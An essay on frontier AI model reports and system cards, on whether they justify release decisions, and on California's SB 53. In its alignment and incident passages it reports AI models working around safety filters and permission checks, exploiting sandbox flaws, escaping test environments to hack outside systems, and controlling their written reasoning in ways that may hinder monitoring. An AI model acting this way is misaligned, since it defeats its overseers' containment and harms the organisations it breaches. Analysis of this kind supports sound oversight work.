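# Reviewing the risk reports published with frontier AI models: do they support responsible release decisions?

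## Model cards, system cards and technical reports

Developers usually publish a document with each AI model they release, describing what the model is for, how they tested it, what risks they found and what they did about them. Companies call this document a model card, system card or technical report, and "model report" is used here for all three. Outsiders rely on these reports to judge whether a release was justified, and laws in California and the European Union now set requirements for some of them.

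The terms "model card", "system card" and "technical report" once had different meanings. The distinctions have blurred in the long documents published with frontier models, the most capable models of their time, but they still help explain what those documents contain.

### The model card

Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu, Andrew Zaldivar and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018; conference paper 2019). They wanted people choosing between models to compare them on ethics, inclusion and fairness as well as on the usual performance scores. The card was meant to be "a page or two in length", according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). It had nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance might vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data,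 quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

Reporting results by group was central to model cards. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to break performance down by cultural, demographic or phenotypic group, and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. For example, a smile detector with a good overall score may still misread older faces. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts that they wrote sample cards for two models, a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. Each of these models does one narrow job, so its developer can state the intended use in a line and put the errors in a small table. A general-purpose chatbot has too many uses to describe so briefly, which is probably one reason later documents went beyond the format.

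Many developers adopted the model card without completing it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among those developers completed least often.

### System cards, technical reports and their merger

Unlike a model card, a system card describes a whole product, which may contain several models along with filters, tools and standing instructions. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026), by the research group tairc, takes this distinction from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration and illustrates it with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose between them for each request.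 A user could not have learned how the product would behave from a card for any one of those models.

Technical reports come from research publishing. In its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind calls them "similar to academic papers" and says they cover a model's capabilities, limitations and benchmark performance.

Most frontier developers now mix model cards, system cards and technical reports, so a reader cannot tell from the title which kind of document to expect. Anthropic's system cards describe the model, the test results, the product's safeguards and the reasons for release in one file. xAI kept the older name for its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), but the card opens with the company's risk management framework and two categories of severe risk, malicious use and loss of control, instead of the nine headings of 2019. Google splits the material between a short model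 card, a separate safety report and, for some models, a technical report. Meta titled the equivalent document for its Muse Spark model "Safety & Preparedness Report". Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines it alongside the others.

The content of these documents has changed too. The blog post *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* (2025) complained that competition had turned what was once a "nutrition facts" label into a document mostly about safety testing, in which developers no longer gave details of architecture and training data. Competition explains the missing architecture details better than the added safety material, which more likely stems from developers' own promises. Anthropic, for example, has committed to testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the results.

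### Five terms

Such commitments are part of a safety framework, which sets a developer's standing rules on which severe risks it tests for, what results trigger safeguards and who decides on release. For example, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to identifying the capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm, testing for them throughout the model's life and planning mitigations. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

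A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged for the first time that a model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that threshold can find unknown security flaws and devise attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

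Testers can miss such an ability if they do not try hard enough to bring it out. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and training they use to bring it out. When Anthropic's experts tested a recent model on biological weapons, they used a "helpful-only" version, without the usual refusals, and gave it web search and research tools.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk, such as refusal training, filters, access limits, or security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Filters in Claude Fable 5.2 block requests to write software exploits, and an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

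Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Anthropic, for example, judges that with all its protections in place, the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons is low "but still not negligible".

### Inside a current system card

That last judgement comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. Both names refer to the same model. Fable is the public version, with filters on high-risk biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is for vetted users. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, and its card appears to open with the same sequence of chapters, judging by the section numbers in thezvi's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). After a four-page summary and a contents list, the September card is organised as follows.

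| Part of the card | Pages | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, including training | 11–13 | 3 |
| Severe risks under the safety framework | 14–44 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 45–58 | 14 |
| Ordinary harms | 59–76 | 18 |
| Safety when acting as an agent | 77–89 | 13 |
| Alignment | 90–138 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 139–165 | 27 |
| Capabilities | 166–205 | 40 |
| Appendix | from 206 | – |

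Anthropic describes the model's training in about a page. It lists the kinds of data it used (public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models) but gives no quantities. It also describes how its web crawler behaves and gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026.

**Dangerous capabilities.** The chapter on severe risks begins with chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of new types of weapon.

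Experts worked through weapons scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, and 0.58 on questions about virology images, where experts averaged 0.221. On a test of designing DNA fragments that get past DNA-synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1, and treats it as if it has. It placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", because of weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch.

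The same chapter covers the automation of AI research. Anthropic judged that the model had not doubled the pace of the company's progress and was not close to replacing its senior researchers. METR, an outside evaluator, reported findings consistent with a low risk in this area.

The document describes the biology safeguards beside the biology results and the cybersecurity safeguards after the hacking tests, with no separate chapter on safeguards. In the hacking tests, the model matched or beat every earlier Claude model. Anthropic gave the cybersecurity filters a wide safety margin, accepting that they would block some harmless work, and had both its own staff and outsiders try to break them.

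**Ordinary harms.** Here Anthropic reports on child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political even-handedness, social bias and elections. Results were mixed, and the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Seven pages cover bias and integrity, the topics closest to the group-by-group results of 2019.

Anthropic tested the model as an agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor. The tests checked whether it would help with malicious tasks and whether it would obey hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. On a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds on manipulation. Anthropic considered this result inconclusive because the test had become so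 easy that it no longer distinguished between models, and because its targets were simulated people.

**Alignment.** The longest chapter covers whether the model does what its developer and users intend. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. The model was also unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. The chapter also discusses how far to trust the assessment itself.

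The contents list has no chapter on the decision to release. The reasoning is in the summary and the opening pages on severe risk, and most of it describes changes to the August 2026 Risk Report, which covers all of Anthropic's models. For example, the rating for catastrophic risk from misalignment has risen from "very low" to "low", and the explanation is in the Risk Report. Readers need both documents to follow the full argument.

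### How much the documents differ

OpenAI arranges similar material differently. The contents list of its GPT-6 Astra card, published two days after Anthropic's, starts with ordinary harms and attempts to defeat the model's refusals, followed by health, alignment and monitoring. The thresholds of the Preparedness Framework appear only on page 71. In the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published ten weeks later, OpenAI moved the framework assessment forward, placing it directly after training and internal use.

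Anthropic's system cards grew quickly for a time. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 had 150 pages (dave.engineer, *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card*, 2025). Three months later, the card for Opus 4.6 had 212 (ypyl, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, 2026), and by May 2026 the card for Opus 4.8 had 244 (*Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table*, 2026).

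A July 2026 post compared the lengths of reports on frontier models, listing 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also gives 319 pages for Fable 5, but the contents list for Fable 5.1 ends at page 210, so Anthropic's cards have not grown with every release. GPT-6 Astra's card is probably well over 77 pages, given the page on which its framework assessment starts. The Gemini 3 figure seems to cover only the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a safety report that Google DeepMind publishes separately from the model card. The company's *Frontier Safety* page refers readers to that report for full results and to the model card for a summary.

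Page counts also combine material on different subjects. Model welfare and general capabilities fill 67 pages of the Fable 5.1 card, nearly a third of it, and neither is mainly about danger to people. Still, the cards do differ in substance. For July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a moderate level of detail for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and nothing for DeepSeek's R1. Reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card in *GPT 5.5* (2026), thezvi called the card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and doubted that its tests would detect a new dangerous capability.

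Developers also revise these documents after release. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026, correcting health scores distorted by a misconfigured test and expanding the stated limitations of its alignment tests. Anthropic began correcting its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after publication. It fixed figures labelled with the wrong model's name and corrected which effort setting had produced the model's best result on one benchmark. Reviewers should therefore note the date of the version they used.

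### Who reads them, and for what

Regulators want to know whether a developer has followed its own rules and the law. The useful parts for them are the thresholds, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, and basic facts such as which legal entity is responsible for the model. Anthropic, for example, names its Irish subsidiary as the provider in the European Economic Area.

An adopter, meaning an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, has the narrower concern of whether the results apply to the version it will run. Often they do not apply directly. Anthropic ran many of its tests on Mythos 5.1, while most customers get Fable 5.1, and OpenAI runs its main tests of harmful requests without the product's outer layer of safeguards. The real product may well be safer than it appears from these results, but an adopter that adds its own tools and data also creates conditions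 that neither company tested.

Researchers want enough detail about methods to check a result or compare it with another developer's, and they want to see how a score led to a decision. Reviewing the biology results for Mythos 5.2, thezvi asked what higher number would have triggered the next threshold.

Journalists need findings they can state in one sentence. For example, Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. These figures mean little without the test conditions, which the article also reported. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it.

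The public gets the least from these documents. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) noted a concern that even the short cards of 2019 served practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. A parent reading the GPT-6 Astra card would learn that the model did better than its predecessor in all six categories of teenage safety, including self-harm and eating disorders. The parent would not learn how often it fails teenagers in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases and warns against reading the scores as estimates of that frequency.

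## Stating what a report must show to justify a release

A model report can inform the developer's decision to release the model, an adopter's decision to use it, and a public authority's decision to intervene.

The developer has to judge whether the risk is acceptable given everyone who will have access to the model, including people who mean harm. To judge this, the developer needs tests of the worst the model can do, evidence about its safeguards, and a rule for how much risk is too much.

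An adopter needs to know how the model will behave in the setting where it will be used. NIST, the US standards institute, advises organisations in its AI Risk Management Framework to base the decision to deploy a system on its risks, impacts, costs and benefits in context. For example, a clinic that wants summaries of patient notes needs error rates on notes like its own, which tests of what a model knows about nerve agents do not provide.

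An authority has to find out early enough to act whether the developer has underestimated a danger to others. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) name three things outsiders need to know about a model: what it can do, whether it reliably does what its users and developers intend, and how it affects the world. Many effects appear only after release, so an authority considering a recall also needs incident reports and usage data, which a document published on release day cannot include. Anderljung and colleagues add that policymakers should not rely on developers' information alone, noting that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years.

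A model report accompanies the developer's own decision, so that is the decision a reviewer can most fairly test it against.

### The links of a release argument

To justify a release, a developer has to connect a possible harm to its decision through eight links:

1. a described way in which harm could occur
2. a test relevant to that harm
3. the result
4. a threshold fixed before the test
5. safeguards, with evidence that they work
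6. the residual risk, with a reason for accepting it
7. the people who decided
8. what would reverse the decision

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model over the internet. The case and all its figures are invented.

The developer first describes the harm. A criminal gang with no skilled hacker uses the model to break into a small company, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. Such gangs can already infect an employee's laptop with a fake email, but they cannot get from there to the company's main server. The test therefore covers that step. Testers remove the model's refusals, give it common hacking tools and have it try 200 times to reach the main server on copies of small companies' networks. It succeeds 60 times, or in 30% of attempts. Months earlier, the developer had published a rule that it would not release a model without safeguards if this success rate exceeded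 5%.

So it adds a filter that blocks requests for help with intrusions. Skilled testers repeat the 200 attempts on the protected product, doing all they can to get round the filter, and succeed twice, or 1% of the time. From police and insurance data, the developer estimates that gangs would make about 40 serious attempts a year with the model, which at 1% means 0.4 successful attacks a year. But two successes are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, or about 1.4 successful attacks a year. Even that is below the limit of two a year that the developer had set beforehand, on the grounds that companies' own security staff would use the model to prevent many more.

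The chief executive approves the release on a stated date. The head of security had objected in writing that gangs might make far more than 40 attempts, and the developer publishes the objection with its answer. The developer also commits to counting the attempts and withdrawing access if they pass 55 in a year, the number at which the high estimate reaches two attacks.

Each link does separate work, as becomes clear when one of them is missing.

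| Missing link | What no longer follows |
|---|---|
| Way harm could occur | That the 30% matters. It is a score on a hacking exercise, and readers cannot tell whether the filter blocks the right requests. |
| Relevant test | That the model helps gangs, or that it does not. A score on a written exam in computer security would not settle whether it can get from a laptop to a server. |
| Result | Anything about the model. Readers learn only that a test took place. |
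| Threshold fixed beforehand | That the result decided whether the model needed safeguards. The developer could have chosen a limit of 35% after seeing the score. |
| Evidence that safeguards work | That the filter lowers the risk. The best available estimate is still 30%, or 12 attacks a year. |
| Residual risk and reason for accepting it | That the release is acceptable. Readers know the filter stops 99% of attempts, but not how many attacks will succeed or why that number is tolerable. |
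| Who decided | That someone with the authority to refuse saw the objection and can answer for overruling it. |
| What would reverse the decision | That the conclusion will last. If gangs made 400 attempts a year, about four would succeed, and the developer would have promised nothing. |

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that naming the decision-maker is central, though leaving out the name does not make the risk estimate wrong and some reviewers may see it as a formality. The paper calls for a named person for every consequential decision. It also calls for a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and whether the decision could still be undone, made before anyone acts on the decision. If an objection is logged only afterwards, the record shows that the company heard it but not that it could have changed anything.

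Developers usually publish the standing roles in their decision process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called that framework its foundation. A reviewer can learn from these roles who should have decided, but not what the group recommended for a particular model or whether leadership agreed.

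The conditions for reversing a release decision should follow from the argument for release, as the figure of 55 attempts does in the example. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers measure after release what they had previously assumed. A developer that relied on a certain refusal rate would track the actual rate. It would reopen its assessment if someone found a new way around the refusals or if new tools made the model much more capable.

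### When a risk is acceptable

In the example, the limit of two attacks a year is the hardest figure to defend. It is a risk acceptance criterion, which an organisation sets before assessing a risk to define how much it will tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how older industries set these criteria by combining the severity of a harm with its likelihood. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

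Between two such limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that they may stop reducing it only when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. If the invented release fell between the limits, the developer could not justify it with the estimate of 1.4 attacks alone. It would also have to show that a cheap extra measure, such as checking customers' identities, would reduce the risk only slightly.

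AI companies mostly do without criteria of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted that companies with a defined limit for release had based it on what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues describe the same practice two years later. Such a capability threshold determines when a developer should add safeguards, but not when those safeguards are good enough. The usual wording leaves that open, as in OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% on this point. The company had not explained why the risk would stay tolerable once a model had crossed its danger threshold and the promised safeguards were in place.

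This reluctance is understandable, because nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the likelihood of the next, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty behind false precision. The example could give a firm figure of 40 attempts a year only because it was invented. Multiplying likelihood by severity also fails for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite, and they turn to ALARP to address this problem. ALARP probably does not solve it, since hardly any cost is disproportionate to preventing an unlimited harm. A developer can still state in words what risk it will tolerate and why, and a reviewer can reasonably ask it to do so.

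Some developers avoid setting an absolute limit by arguing from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, such as the models competitors already sell. The argument is sound if the baseline stays fixed. When every company measures itself against the others' latest models, each release can add only a little risk while the total keeps rising, which Ziosi and colleagues compare to slowly boiling a frog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) partly guards against this by requiring the company's periodic Risk Reports to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports, but the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve them when marginal risk plays a major part in the case for going ahead.

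A developer also has to combine its judgments of the model's separate risks. The example covers only ransomware, and the same model would need a separate chain of argument for biological weapons, loss of control and any other serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' frameworks provide for judging each risk separately but often leave out how to combine them, including whether a single unacceptable risk should block a release.

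Risk management standards are more definite about procedure than about limits. Under the general standard ISO 31000 and the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, an organisation sets its criteria, assesses the risk and compares the risk with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation reduces it and assesses it again, and it releases the product only when the remaining risk meets the criteria. It must also record the results and have the appropriate level of management review them. In safety-critical fields, it often has to show that it could not reasonably reduce the risk further. In its AI playbook, NIST asks for an explicit determination of whether development or deployment should proceed, and describes it as standard practice to formally weigh a system's risks against its benefits.

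These standards would rule out a release in which the developer tested the model, added safeguards and did not reassess the risk. However, they don't specify whether two ransomware attacks a year is too many. Most of the AI standards also predate frontier models and were written for systems with a narrow purpose. European rules go further by requiring developers to give a regulator their reasons for release, and by calling for a safety margin to cover weak tests and safeguards that fail. In the example, the developer leaves such a margin by relying on the 3.6% instead of the 1%.

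### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries call a complete argument of this kind a safety case. The developer uses evidence to argue, step by step, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, and operators of railways, oil platforms and military aircraft now also write safety cases.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the scope (the conditions under which it holds), the objectives (what counts as safe enough), the arguments and the evidence. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. To make a safety case, even a developer that has fully followed its own safety framework must still explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

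Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside testers who attack the model, and a forecast of how much users will improve it after release. The case no longer holds once improvements exceed a set allowance, which includes a year's expected progress in prompting and tools. Such tests can hardly establish a probability as small as one in ten million, and Buhl and colleagues expect that early safety cases will have to state their objectives in words instead of numbers.

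The simplest argument for safety is that the model cannot do serious harm even if someone tries to make it. This inability argument depends on a rule-out claim, meaning a claim that test results show the model lacks a dangerous capability. Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that inability arguments would fail as models improved, and that developers would have to argue instead that controls prevent the harm, that the model can be trusted not to cause it, or that other AI systems have verified its safety. Developers have reached that point for some risks. OpenAI has judged GPT-6 Astra to be at the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity, and Anthropic treats its recent models as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons. The case for release there now depends on safeguards, and the methods for proving that safeguards work are less developed.

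Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that most proposed AI safety cases begin when the model is finished. They argue that an airliner is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, not because it did not crash in testing. A full safety case would start with choices such as what to remove from the training data and continue until the developer retired the model. A case written only to support a release can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

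Ziosi and colleagues' deeper worry is that a safety case cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of, so it may create false confidence about a technology that changes this fast. Little empirical evidence shows that safety cases prevent accidents, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners think they do. Given these doubts, a reviewer has no strong reason to insist on a formal safety case. A developer can set out the eight links in ordinary prose, and a reviewer can check the reasoning in the same way.

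### The company's private file

The main objection to judging a release by its report is that the company does not base its decision on the report. Executives see internal results, hear from their staff and can ask questions, so a link missing from the published report may be in the company's files.

The two sets of documents differ. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and said that an internal Capability Report disclosed these limitations. In February 2026 it published the "external-facing version" of a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Its current policy provides for sharing complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, while the public gets a redacted version. Some of this secrecy protects people, since the developer in the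 example would help the gangs if it published the two methods that got past its filter.

The decision may well have been sound, as the objection says, but the publication does not show that it was, and readers outside the company have only the publication. A release is unsupported if the published record lacks a necessary link, and unsafe if it exposes people to an unacceptable risk. A release can be one without being the other. If the developer in the example had left the second round of tests out of its report, the filter would still have stopped 99% of attempts, so the release would have been unsupported but no more dangerous. If the developer had published every link on ransomware, but then found that stalkers were using the model to trace their victims, a harm it had never considered, the release would be unsafe even though the ransomware argument still held.

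Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar distinction when they propose that reviews after an accident judge the decision rather than the outcome. A reviewer would ask whether the company disclosed its evidence, stated its uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They argue that judging by outcomes alone leads surgeons to keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

Anthropic accepts much of this in its own rules. Under its policy, a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" if a reader of only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. An outside reviewer must then see the fuller text and comment publicly. However, this requirement applies only to reports covering a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Below that threshold, Anthropic can publish an equally redacted report without outside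 review, unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

A finding that a release is unsupported therefore does not show that the model is dangerous or that one developer is safer than another. It also does not mean that the developer should publish everything. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a duty to disclose test results could lead some companies to test less thoroughly.

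Still, a developer can nearly always disclose that a link exists without disclosing its contents. It can state that outside testers attacked the filter, how often they succeeded and who has seen the methods. Buhl and colleagues find it hard to imagine that, in practice, a company would have good reasons for confidence that it could not write down or communicate at all. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a company keep the contents of a decision record secret, but never its existence. The public would learn who owned the decision and whether anyone had challenged it, and a supervisor would read the rest.

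Kolt and colleagues propose a system of responsible reporting in which only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of development, such as a model's design and the computing power behind upcoming training runs. Test results, reports of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed information of their own. In the example, rival companies would learn about the weaknesses in the filter and could check their own filters.

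They expect companies to hesitate for fear of lawsuits, bad publicity and lost trade secrets. They therefore suggest removing developers' names from some of the reports that rivals see and protecting companies from liability arising from taking part. Developers could also pay a deposit and get it back as they cooperate, and a law could penalise false reporting. All of this depends on agencies that can understand the material and keep it secure, a capacity that, according to the paper, governments still have to build.

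The general public is not a recipient in this scheme. A government could receive a complete and convincing argument for a release while the published report stayed as thin as before, and outsiders would learn of the difference only if the agency announced its conclusion.

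## Collecting the documents and checking them against the law

A reviewer has to know what the developer had published by the day it released the model, and what it added or changed afterwards. This usually takes more than one download, because the case for a release is often spread across several documents with different dates.

### Assembling the record

The record for Claude Fable 5.1 consists of the system card, the August 2026 Risk Report, the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force on release day, and METR's findings. A reviewer of Gemini 3 Pro needs the model card, the separate safety report, and the Frontier Safety Framework. If a developer has revised a card, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, the record should include every version.

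Developers often put a revised file at the same web address as the old one. A reviewer should therefore save a copy on release day, or look for one in a public web archive, and note when each document appeared and when it last changed.

A model's release date can be hard to determine. A developer may use the model internally for months, then open it to selected customers, then to subscribers, and finally to everyone. California's law counts from when an outsider gets the model for use, while European rules count from when it is placed on the market, so a reviewer should record the date of each stage.

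A reviewer also needs the version of the safety framework that was in force when the model was released. A reviewer who judged a March release by a framework rewritten in May could hold the developer to promises it had not yet made, or miss promises that the rewrite removed.

Outside evaluations tend to be published last, and some testers release their findings weeks after the developer's report. Under the EU's code for AI developers, a company may ask outside testers to hold back their findings for up to 30 business days, and for longer in exceptional cases. The lack of a published outside evaluation on release day is therefore weak evidence that nobody did one.

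After collecting the documents, the reviewer can match them to the rules. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the third draft of the EU code, listing relevant excerpts from companies' public documents for each measure. Readers can check a match by comparing two short passages, but this cannot establish that a company did what it wrote. A reviewer working today would have to repeat the matching against the final code.

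### Late and missing reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card and published a short one about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the model was still experimental, although the public could already use it. xAI also launched Grok 4 without a card, on 9 July 2025. The *Grok 4 Model Card* is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

During those weeks, adopters lacked the developers' account of the risks when deciding whether to use the models. The delay also makes the eventual report harder to interpret. A test run after release cannot have informed the release decision, and a late report may describe a version the developer has since adjusted. Unless the report gives dates for its tests, readers cannot tell which results the company had when it decided to release the model.

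Until the cards appeared, both releases were unsupported, though not necessarily unsafe. Google may have had every result in March. A reviewer should still record how many days passed between each release and its card, even if the card is good.

Some evidence emerges only after a model's risk report is published. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during a test. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, the models got past the protections of an isolated test environment, partly through an unknown flaw in internal software, and reached the internet. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents of its own. A testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly given Claude real internet access in an exercise meant to be a simulation, and the model entered the systems of three organisations.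 These incidents bear on how well both companies contain their models, but reports published before that summer could not include them. A reviewer should therefore add incident disclosures to the record and date them like the other documents.

### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers to publish a report when they release a model. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and convened a working group to design a new policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In SB 53's findings, legislators wrote that not all developers' reporting was consistent or sufficient to protect the public. The full text is in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

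The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a smaller company has exceeded it, since many developers do not disclose how much computing power they used. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

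Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A developer could fit all of this on half a page without mentioning a risk.

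The requirements on risk apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can put the summaries in a system card instead of a separate document. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail, so a company that publishes only a few pages could comply by adding a few more. Companies that already publish hundreds of pages probably have little to add.

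"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The only exception is for third parties who get the model primarily to develop or evaluate it. Labelling a model "experimental" would therefore not be enough to postpone the report. A developer could argue that a public preview is a form of evaluation, but that would be hard to defend for a chatbot open to any subscriber. Google and xAI did not break this law in 2025, because it was not yet in force.

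A large developer must also publish its safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer could therefore change a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and publish the change four weeks later. The version on its website on release day might then be out of date, so a reviewer should check again a month after the release.

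**Catastrophic risk.** Everything the law requires on risk depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
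- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

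The invented ransomware gang from the previous section would fall outside this definition because an attack on one small company would cause far less than $1 billion in damage. Even a much larger attack would probably not qualify if the gang directed the model at each step, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The definition also leaves out harms that build up one person at a time, such as bad advice to people at risk of suicide. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about the harms its users are most likely to face.

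**Redactions and confidential reports.** Developers may redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require them to send it to the state. A reviewer can at least count the redactions and note which lack an explanation.

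A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier draft of the bill would have made the assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement late in the process.

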